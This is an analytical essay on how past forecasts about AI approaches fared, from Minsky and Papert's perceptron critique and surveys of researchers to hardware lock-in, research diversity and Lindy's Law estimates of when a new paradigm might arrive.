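Suppose the retina has only two points, each association unit sees one of them, and the output unit should fire when exactly one point is on. The weights w₁ and w₂ then have to satisfy three conditions:

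- With neither point on, the unit stays off, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first point on, it fires, so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second point on, it fires, so w₂ > θ.

Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both points are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this. An extra unit that takes both points as input and fires only when both are on solves the problem. If w₁ and w₂ are 1, θ is 0.5 and the extra unit has a weight of −2, two active points give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below θ, so the output stays off.

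In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that this remedy scales badly. Deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even requires at least one association unit connected to the entire retina. In Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine, each unit was connected to at most 40 of the retina's 400 points. Deciding whether a figure is in one piece also requires units with more connections as the retina grows. The proofs are correct, and they show that one layer of learned weights cannot solve these problems by combining information from small parts of the retina.

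Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of learned weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Other researchers rejected it in the 1980s, when they trained such networks with backpropagation. Every leading LLM now has many learned layers.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had pointed out this gap in a 1970 review. Block called the single-layer perceptron "a temporary handhold" and thought that the potential of more complex ones was mostly unexplored. He also noted that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so failing at this hardly disqualifies a model of human perception. Papert later conceded in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that people had read the book as proof that the neural approach was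 dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He still thought reports of powerful new networks were seriously exaggerated, and did not expect any of the competing schools to win outright.

Olazaran argues that mathematics alone did not end the dispute. Two of the three main American groups in Olazaran's account had left neural networks by the late 1960s, before the book came out, after failing to find a good way to train several layers. Symbolic AI also had more money. Its backer ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give a project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, while the Navy office that supported Rosenblatt gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000. Papert acknowledges that there was some hostility behind the book and that it was partly meant to stop neural networks from absorbing funds. The pessimistic forecast probably helped make itself true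 for a decade, because a field with few people and little money produces few results.

Olazaran goes too far, though, in claiming that the criticism was no more rational than the defence. The defenders had no method for training the networks they promised. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Minsky and Papert's pessimism was reasonable advice for the 1970s, but they misjudged the school's long-term prospects.

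Researchers in the symbolic school were much less cautious about their own prospects. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. But when Darrach asked other AI researchers about the forecast, a common response was "give us 15 years".

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

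In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year industrial plan based on a forecast about symbolic AI. The planners expected logic to become the foundation of computing. In a logic programming language such as Prolog, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer derives the answers. The planners reasoned that computers could hold conversations, translate and give expert advice if hundreds of processors made such derivations at once. The forecast drew on the early success of expert systems and on Japan's strength in electronics.

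The project spent about $400 million. Its engineers built parallel computers with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs fast, but they did not build the conversing machines. Few companies wanted special hardware for logic when ordinary computers were improving quickly. American workstations designed for Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, also failed commercially, and Senator attributes this to general-purpose machines that cost far less.

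The planners were right that AI would need massively parallel hardware, but today's AI chips mainly multiply the weights of neural networks. Being broadly right about the hardware was little use without the right algorithm. The project also shared Cyc's main assumption, that a machine could become intelligent by deriving conclusions from explicit statements.

### The survey of 2012 and 2013

The forecasts described so far came from people with a school to promote. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a broader survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran from November 2012 to spring 2013. They invited about 550 people and got 170 replies. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many of 17 options as they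 liked. The table compares the main results with the leading LLM-based systems of 2026.

| Approach | Share choosing it | Role in leading systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Little direct role |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Little direct role, though harnesses also add memory and tools |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Little direct role |
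| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | The core of the system |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Essential |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Essential |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Mainly in robots |
| Methods "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% | Possibly the transformer |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | Occasional search around an LLM |
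| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Tools such as proof checkers |

Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which are most of what is needed to build an LLM, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. About 60% of respondents did not choose neural networks, even though one called AlexNet had recently won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, in autumn 2012. The most-cited AI researchers, whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed as a separate group, did no better. The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which 46% of respondents from AGI conferences chose, compared with none of the most-cited researchers.

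The shares for all 17 options add up to about 470%, so the average respondent chose nearly five options. If people had chosen five at random, each option would have got about 29%. Neural networks did somewhat better than that and logic somewhat worse, so respondents leaned slightly in the right direction. Cognitive science led neural networks by eight points, but that is too small a lead to show that the field had firmly backed the wrong approach.

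The list left out reinforcement learning, now a standard part of LLM training. A respondent who believed in it could only choose a vaguer option, such as a method known to at least one investigator. A third of respondents expected a completely unknown method to contribute, and it is unclear how to score them. The transformer did not exist in 2013, so they were right if a new network design counts. If "unknown" means something other than learned weights, they have not yet been proved right.

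The sample was also unusual, since two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and only 29 came from the 100 most-cited researchers. But cognitive scientists voting for their own field do not explain why cognitive science came first. PT-AI's results page for the survey lists 107 computer scientists and only 14 people from psychology or cognitive science.

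Some of the answers are hard to take literally. About 30 people chose the option that no method would ever contribute, but only seven answered "never" when asked by what year such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options, which they included partly to get people thinking before they gave dates.

Even with a perfect sample, the results would not show that the respondents were wrong. Those who chose cognitive science claimed only that it might contribute a lot, not that it would be enough. And as of 2026, no system has clearly met the survey's standard of being able to do most human professions. If the missing ability turns out to be continual learning, and neuroscience supplies it, the 42% who chose neuroscience will have chosen well. The ranking poorly describes how AI progressed in the thirteen years after the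 survey, but it may still prove a fair forecast of how AGI arrives.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

By the time of the next large survey, neural networks had become the leading school, and the main dispute was whether scaling them up would be enough to achieve AGI. AAAI published that survey in March 2025, with 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. The best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The quoted wording comes from van der Weij's summary of the survey on the forum LessWrong.

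That wording covers more than language models, and it leaves "current" undefined. In early 2025, "current" could have meant only larger networks trained on more text, or it could have included training by reward and long reasoning, which OpenAI had already introduced. "Scaling" also excludes adding new parts. The 76% could therefore include both people who expected AGI to be an LLM with continual learning and people who considered neural networks a dead end.

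Press accounts blurred these differences. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* correctly describes the question as one about scaling existing AI systems, but its headline mentions only language models. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, presents doubt that the current approach is sufficient as a claim that it is wrong. It is also unclear how many people answered the question behind the 76% figure. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and only about 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the figure may not represent all 475 respondents.

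In the reasoning section, respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 24.8% said at least 75%. Roughly 260 people took this section, so if all of them answered the question, about 160 said at least 50%.

What they meant is hard to know because nobody has defined a unit for measuring how symbolic a system is. An agent that calls a code interpreter and a proof checker might be a third symbolic by number of parts but almost entirely neural by share of computation. A few months later, OpenAI's model won Olympiad gold without tools, which counts against the forecast on the most natural reading. A defender could reply that contest problems cover only part of human reasoning, or that symbolic checkers may have graded the model's work during training, but neither reply supports 50%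 as a minimum.

Self-selection probably inflated the figure, a bias AAAI warns about. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research, and many people who study reasoning work on symbolic methods. The embodied AI section shows a similar effect, with 75% of those who chose it agreeing that embodiment is important for the future of AI.

The 76% have fared better than the 61.8%, mainly because their claim was about AGI, which has no agreed test. Few of the 76% can have expected the progress that LLMs have since made in games and mathematics. But according to The Decoder, the shortcomings that the AAAI panel saw in early 2025 also included poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past episodes. Agents now plan much better and keep useful notes, but they still lack continual learning, so doubters can still argue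 that something is missing. Both groups answered before most of the evidence was available, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say at the end of 2026.

### Supporters, sceptics and the direction of error

Supporters of a school have usually expected success too soon, as Simon, Lenat and the Fifth Generation's planners did. Critics have tended to underestimate rival schools, as Minsky and Papert did with multilayer networks and Lenat did with learning from text.

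Researchers as a group were not always optimistic, even in the early decades. Müller and Bostrom recall a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years, or after 2022. At a conference at Dartmouth in 2006, 41% of 123 voters said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. It is too early to judge those answers, but "never" seems much less plausible now than it did then. Many researchers in 2006 probably expected too little progress, whereas enthusiasts in the 1950s and 1960s had expected too much.

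Researchers' choices of what to work on are also a kind of forecast, and they have followed events more than anticipated them. Senator counted the papers at AAAI's main conference with "Large Language Model" or "LLM" in their titles and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, but the surge came only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The count misses earlier papers that used other names for such models, so it exaggerates how sudden the change was. It still suggests that most people in the field did not see the value of LLMs until the public did.

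Sceptics of the leading school have a better record than its supporters on forecasts that general intelligence would arrive by a given date. A sarcastic *Letter to the Editor* about Simon's speech advised would-be prophets never to make negative predictions, but so far the negative prediction has been right every time such a date has passed. This record was easy to achieve, because someone who knew nothing about AI and rejected every such forecast would have done equally well.

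On narrower questions, sceptics have been more accurate in some periods than in others. Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of hand-written rules. Since 2020, sceptics of LLMs have repeatedly pointed to missing abilities that the models then acquired, sometimes within months, as with efficient play in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Predicting which approach will succeed is harder than predicting which will fail. Among the critics of symbolic AI, Rosenblatt and Block backed multilayer networks, which later replaced it as the leading school, but they could not say how to train them. Brooks and Dreyfus were just as sure that symbolic AI had gone wrong, but both stressed the importance of the body, which plays little part in today's most general systems. If one of today's sceptics is right that LLMs will fall short, that will be little evidence that the alternative they favour will work.

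## Why can the present schools be a poor guide to future architectures?

Some of those forecasters were careless, but even a careful one could go wrong by starting from the present schools. Today's successful schools got good results partly because they happened to have suitable computers and enough money. A list of present schools also leaves out any approach that no one has thought of yet.

### Chips and the survival of ideas

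Researchers can't see whether an AI idea works until they run it on a machine. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, rather than because they are better than their rivals.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and had used it to train convolutional networks, the design that later transformed image recognition. But they mostly had ordinary processors, which are good at running long sequences of varied instructions and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network mainly repeats simple multiplications on huge tables of numbers, so large networks were impractical on these processors. Graphics processors, developed for video games and films, happened to be very good at such repeated multiplications. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores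 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

A method can look worse than a less efficient rival if the chip suits it poorly. Suppose method A needs a tenth as many operations as method B to learn a task, but a certain chip runs A at 1% of its top speed and B at 50%. A then takes five times as long as B. Something similar may have happened to capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to capture how the parts of an object fit together. Hooker cites a 2019 paper reporting that they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for neural networks. Developing a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so making one for an unproven idea was a large risk.

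Both the available chips and a lack of large labelled datasets held neural networks back. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and this is also true of newer examples. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage at once and refines it in several steps. But in February 2025 the startup Inception Labs released a text-diffusion model that wrote over 1,000 tokens a second on standard Nvidia processors, so hardware is probably not the main obstacle to text diffusion.

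Researchers can also influence the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would help create a market for it. This is much easier for a school that already has paying customers.

Given the hardware lottery, an approach's neglect is not good evidence that it can't work. But there is little reason to expect such an approach to succeed soon, because companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that multiply tables of numbers, and whatever wins in the next few years will probably have to run on them.

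### Lock-in

Economists call it "lock-in" when a design stays dominant because so many people already use it. In the 1980s Brian Arthur showed how this can happen by chance. In a simplified version of his model, each new researcher joins school A or school B. Half prefer A by 5 points, half prefer B by 5 points, and every colleague already in a school adds 0.1 points to its appeal. Once A leads by more than 50 people, even those who prefer B join A, and each new arrival widens the gap. If people arrive in random order, one school will eventually get such a lead, but luck determines which, so the winner isn't necessarily the better school.

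Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, give the example of nuclear power, where early military demand favoured a reactor design less suited to civilian use. They see a similar risk with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Its success attracts investment, which pays for more data and better chips, and these bring further success. A researcher who keeps working on an alternative bears the cost, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

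But lock-in has not been permanent in AI. For decades, symbolic AI had more money than neural networks, as well as its own programming languages and specialised machines, and neural networks still displaced it.

Benchmarks can either strengthen lock-in or help to break it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises work by Koch and Peterson, who partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several rival methods around 2014. Benchmarks suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale. The choice of test set can also determine which method looks better, a problem that *Position* (2026) discusses as the "benchmark lottery". But Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma until it achieved striking results on ImageNet, a test that everyone in the field understood. A shared test helps an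 unpopular school that can already win, but not one that needs another ten years of development first.

### Measurements of research diversity

If lock-in is happening now, AI papers should be covering a narrower range of topics. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary, then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same summaries, to identify 750 topics. They discarded 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret.

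They measured diversity in three ways, which can give different answers. Balance depends only on how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Rao–Stirling index also considers how different the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum covers every pair. Suppose a field has equal shares of vision networks, language networks and logic. If the two kinds of network are 0.2 apart and each is 0.9 from logic, D is about 0.22. If logic then shrinks to 10% and the others grow to 45% each, D falls to about 0.12. The third measure, devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, ignores the shares, so it would stay the same as long as somebody still wrote about logic.

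Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues therefore found mainly that AI research had stopped broadening, so "narrowing" slightly overstates their result.

Private companies made up about 10% of the organisations involved in AI papers, ten times their share in other fields. In random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, those involving companies were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising and graphics processors, and did relatively little on symbolic or evolutionary methods. Their papers also received about twice as many citations, even after adjusting for topic. The evidence about individual organisations is weaker, because the company effect is smaller than its standard error in several of the statistical models. MIT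 and Stanford, as well as Google and Microsoft, had some of the narrowest research profiles. These findings do not show that companies caused the change.

Two studies from autumn 2026 instead measure how unequally attention is spread across topics, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every topic gets the same attention and approaches 1 if one topic gets nearly all of it. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) applies it to AI topics, and *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to keywords from all of computer science.

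| Study | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI papers on arXiv up to 2020 | Diversity rises after 2012 and is mostly flat from 2017 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 494,311 from AI conferences and journals, 1990–2021 | Inequality falls until about 2012, then rises |
| Lu and colleagues | 7.2 million in computer science, 1990–2025 | Inequality is flat until 2017, then rises from 0.26 to 0.33 |

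The studies differ on when the change began, perhaps because deep learning took over AI before it affected the rest of computer science. Other evidence supports the general trend. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted fewer than 340 papers a year about language models at five leading conferences up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that computer science papers are growing more alike as researchers gather around deep learning and generative AI, while the range of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed. In software engineering, according to *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), only 4.3% of AI papers question the paradigm or develop alternatives to it.

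A topic can attract more researchers even as its share of published papers falls. The five conferences studied by Khanbayov and Kurban published 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that lost half its share over that period would still have about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. Alternatives to LLMs may therefore be getting more research than ever, even though they look small next to LLM research.

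Lu and colleagues go further and argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would have come. They show that researchers are moving towards AI: 54% of the moves they traced between AI, systems and theory were into AI, so more people entered the field than left it. Their evidence that ideas are running out is much weaker. They count each noun that appears regularly in papers as an idea. This method would miss the transformer's central idea, which was a new use of "attention", a word that was already common. They also acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about LLMs.

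### First steps and dead ends

Even a school that deserves its lead may fail to reach general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus warned of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus describing it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

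The comparison works because everyone already knows that trees don't reach the moon. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, lower than the top of many trees. Nobody could have told from the height that the rocket was a real first step and the monkey's climb was not. But physicists had an equation that could:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without fuel. If the exhaust moves at 3 kilometres per second and fuel makes up nine-tenths of the rocket's mass at launch, the rocket gains 6.9 kilometres per second. Escaping the Earth takes about 11 kilometres per second, so engineers needed faster exhaust or several stages, but no new principle.

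AI has no such equation. Scaling laws come closest, but they predict only the average loss. Nguyen explains that developers can optimise a system's measured performance directly, so the system can keep improving without a good theory of it.

Without a theory, people have to rely on weaker signs. An approach may be a dead end if every new task takes a lot of new work by hand. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from around 1970, could discuss a simulated table of toy blocks in good English, but nobody managed to extend it to ordinary conversation. Success at tasks the developers did not prepare for is a more encouraging sign. By both signs, LLMs look more like progress towards general intelligence than a dead end, because one recipe has produced models that can translate, program and play unfamiliar games. They could still reach a dead end at continual learning, where the evidence is much weaker.

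Critics can extrapolate badly too. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes Dreyfus, who early on described AI's recurrent pattern as "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". That was a fair summary of the 1960s, but it doesn't show that any particular difficulty is permanent. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 ping-pong matches against human players.

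In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", because it would need encyclopedic knowledge of the world. He was right about the translation programs of his time but, like Lenat, did not foresee how much a program could learn from text.

### Ideas nobody has had yet

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that this kind of ignorance is unavoidable. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he wrote, and no rational method can predict that growth, so nobody can predict the course of history. The article *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument for the second premise, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it, as the economics site Mises Wire explains.

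Applied to AI, Popper's argument means that nobody in 2010 could have fully described the transformer without inventing it. The argument is valid for full descriptions, but people often predict that they will learn something without knowing what it will be. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, nobody could have written down the human sequence, but its planners expected to have it by 2005, and they had nearly all of it in 2003. A forecaster can likewise predict some properties of a future AI system, such as the kind of chip it will run on, without knowing its design. If Popper's argument ruled out even these partial forecasts, it would also rule out the sceptic's claim that LLMs will never be enough, because that too is a claim about what people will discover.

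Popper also argued that watching a single process can't establish a general law. In his example, quoted on the website Farnam Street, no matter how carefully someone observes a caterpillar, they won't foresee the butterfly. A rule such as "general methods win in the end" likewise rests on a single history, that of AI. Supporters of the rule can cite chess, speech and vision as separate cases, but all three benefited from the same fall in the cost of computing.

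The philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives fits AI better. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford points out that scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals. This is safe only if the right theory is among those they considered, and he argues that in the past it often was not. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never thought of the alternative that parents and children are alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

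People often argue about AGI by ruling out rivals, as Newell and Simon did for symbol systems and Belle and Marcus do for hybrids.

Suppose a forecaster gives LLMs a 50% chance of leading to the first AGI, hybrids 30% and world models 20%. These add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for an approach not on the list. If the forecaster reserves 25% for unlisted approaches, the others fall proportionally to 37.5%, 22.5% and 15%. Stanford's argument is a good reason to reserve something, but it doesn't establish how much, because nobody can work out how well an undescribed approach fits the evidence.

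The argument is also weaker for engineering than for science. Darwin's theory of heredity was wrong if the particles it proposed did not exist, but several designs might reach general intelligence. An LLM could reach it before anyone thinks of a better architecture. Some philosophers object that modern science overlooks fewer alternatives than Darwin's contemporaries did because it has so many more researchers. Stanford replied in 2015 that peer review and competition for grants make researchers more cautious. The measurements of AI research partly support both sides, since the field has grown enormously and also become more concentrated.

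### Why the leading approach looks final

People inside a successful school may find it especially hard to imagine a successor. Jensen and colleagues, writing for the Computing Community Consortium in 2025, give three reasons. A paradigm's early supporters draw attention to its abilities, so its limits become visible only later. Researchers are busy using those abilities, which leaves little time to ask what comes next. A successor often becomes obvious only in retrospect.

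These reasons explain why a temporary paradigm might look permanent, but a permanent one would look the same, so the appearance is not evidence either way. Jensen and colleagues still consider another shift "virtually inevitable", apparently because AI's earlier paradigms were all replaced. There were only a handful of those, however, and some designs do last. Bicycles, for example, still have the basic layout of the 1885 Rover.

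Jensen and colleagues discussed possible successors with AI researchers and chose six:

| Candidate | Main idea | An obstacle they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic AI | Join neural networks to explicit reasoning | No universal way to do it |
| Neuromorphic AI | Build chips that imitate neurons | Results vary between runs and between machines |
| Embodied AI | Learn by acting in the physical world | Practice is slow and can be unsafe |
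| Multi-agent AI | Let many specialised agents cooperate | Agents must coordinate and resolve conflicts |
| Human-centred AI | Design systems around social interaction with people | AI research would need much more social science |
| Quantum AI | Use quantum computers for search and simulation | Present machines are small and prone to errors |

The list still has the problem it is meant to address. Each candidate needed a credible research approach as well as a goal, which excludes anything nobody has conceived. Jensen and colleagues call the six possible but not necessarily likely, and say that the shift may be towards "a currently unforeseen paradigm".

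The six schools also differ in kind. Neurosymbolic and embodied AI involve rival views of what intelligence needs. Neuromorphic and quantum AI are mainly proposals about hardware, and human-centred AI is largely a goal. Multi-agent AI was supposed to contrast with single LLMs, but by 2026 developers were building teams of agents out of LLMs, as in the theorem-proving system Maestro. So at least one of the six, multi-agent AI, has so far turned out to extend the current paradigm.

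The list is more useful as an argument for funding several approaches at once. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments supported neural networks for decades without foreseeing how well they would work.

### The next approach may already be in print

A list of existing work can still include the eventual winner. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe symbolic AI and neural networks as rivals from early on, so a complete list of schools in 1960 would have included the one that leads today. Lu and colleagues think the seeds of the next cycle are "almost certainly already in the field".

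It is hard to recognise early which research topics will take off. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for signs such as rapid growth and papers at several conferences. They set their criteria using data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics in 2022. Of the 71 topics that met the criteria, 19 (27%) had at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics. Another 11 topics tripled without meeting the criteria.

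The method is better than guessing, but it has a serious weakness because it would probably miss any old idea that needed better hardware to succeed. A topic qualifies only if it first became noticeable within the previous three years, so neural networks would not have qualified in 2011, just before their breakthrough. The method also predicts what researchers will write about, not what will work.

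Even someone who had picked neural networks as the most promising approach in 1960 would have known little about today's architecture. Rosenblatt's perceptron had learned weights, but multilayer training, the transformer and large-scale text prediction all came later. If the next approach has already been published, it may be similarly incomplete.

### Replacement and labels

New methods also replace old ones less completely than talk of paradigms suggests. According to Jensen and colleagues, many techniques that now make neural networks more efficient came from earlier paradigms. AlphaGo kept tree search, and today's agents use proof checkers. If new methods usually add to old ones, the present schools are a fair guide to at least some parts of a future system.

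Some methods do not survive in this way. Researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled statistical models displacing older rule-based work on language. Methods seem to accumulate more often in the tools around a system than at its core. Rules, which once made up entire expert systems, now run or check what a neural network writes. A forecaster can be fairly confident that an AGI will use something like a code interpreter, but much less confident about what kind of system will write the code.

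How much of the present schools survives also depends on how people use their labels. Researchers already disagree about whether an LLM that calls symbolic tools is neurosymbolic. If the first AGI has learned weights, adjusts them by a rule copied from the cortex, practises in a world model and checks its plans with a logic solver, supporters of at least four schools could say they were right.

They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on what would count against their views. Someone who expects LLMs to lead to AGI might concede they were wrong if the first AGI had not learned mainly from text. A supporter of hybrids might concede the same if it worked equally well without its symbolic tools. "The first AGI will contain a neural network" is a safer forecast, but it fits nearly every current proposal, so it gives an engineer very little idea of what to build.

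## How likely is an unforeseen technique, and how suddenly could it take over?

Forecasters can estimate how likely an unforeseen technique is from how often AI research has produced advances of a given size. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who argue that AGI must be a long way off because LLMs can never become AGI. He estimates that, even if they are right about LLMs, there is a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer will arrive within three years, and a 25% chance that one as big as deep learning will arrive within about five.

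### A forecast from age alone

Alexander's figures come from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a derivation in 1993. Suppose we come across some state of affairs at a random moment in its life. It has lasted t years so far and will last T years altogether. The fraction of its life already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The state lasts at least x more years if T is at least t + x, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + x). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 falls below t/(t + x) with exactly that probability, so

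P(at least x more years) = t/(t + x)

Nine years have passed since the transformer. The chance of three more years without an equal advance is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, so the chance that one arrives in that time is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago. Counting from then, the chance of x more years without an equal advance is 16/(16 + x), which falls to 75% when x is a little over five.

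The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock. Alexander's own list of landmarks allows several choices:

| Clock starts | Landmark | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| 2017 | Transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
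| 1967 | Multilayer perceptron | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The starting date depends on how fundamental one thinks the missing change is. Someone who thinks LLMs need only a better training signal can count from 2022 and expect the change soon. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects LLMs, so 2017 suits his view. Alexander's list leaves out backpropagation, and that omission matters to anyone who, like Steven Byrnes, expects a different learning algorithm. Counting from 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, gives a 25% chance of such a change within 13 years and a 50% chance within 40.

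The derivation also assumes that the present is a random moment in the paradigm's life. That is doubtful, because people recognise landmarks only after seeing what they led to. In 2018 few researchers would have considered the transformer as important as deep learning. An equally important idea may have appeared in 2025 without anyone noticing, in which case the derivation counts the paradigm's age from the wrong date.

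Lindy's Law also ignores everything except age. Alexander notes that the easiest discoveries may be gone, but that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems may soon add to it. He expects the growth to matter more, so he treats the rule's waiting times as an upper bound, though he doesn't measure either effect.

The choice of assumption affects long-term estimates much more than short-term ones. If advances like the transformer instead come at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years is 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%, almost the same as Alexander's figure. The chance within 27 years is 95%, compared with 75% under Lindy's Law.

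A one-in-four chance within three years is therefore a reasonable guess for an advance as big as the transformer. It is too high for an unforeseen route to AGI, because the next such advance could come from an existing school, and it might not supply everything AGI lacks. If a third of such advances come from outside the present schools, and half of those supply whatever AGI lacks, the even odds at nine years fall to about one in twelve. Nobody can measure those two fractions, so this figure is only an illustration. Alexander's main conclusion still holds, since it requires only that a new paradigm could plausibly arrive soon.

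### The delay between invention and dominance

An invention also needs time to take over, and in AI that time has varied from a few years to a quarter of a century:

| Method | Early working version | Takeover | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in multilayer networks | 1986 | 2012, in image recognition | 26 years |
| Convolutional networks trained this way | 1989 | 2012, in image recognition | 23 years |
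| Transformer | 2017 | 2022, with ChatGPT | 5 years |
| Long reasoning before an answer | 2022 | 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 | 2 years |

The dates are debatable. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation behind backpropagation in 1970, and counting from then would add 16 years to the first delay. The transformer led most language tests by 2019, and using that date would shorten its delay by three years.

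Banks were already using convolutional networks in the 1990s to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Once large labelled datasets and suitable chips existed, these networks quickly took over image recognition. AlexNet trained for about six days on two gaming graphics cards, and within two years of its win in the ImageNet contest, nearly every entrant used the same kind of network.

Alexander argues that the next paradigm will take over faster than the transformer did because the data centres already exist. He writes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and that a laboratory that found a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. The argument is convincing about buildings and chips. But Alexander's own list has training on human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022, so the delay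 before ChatGPT also came from the need for another idea, which more data centres would not have supplied.

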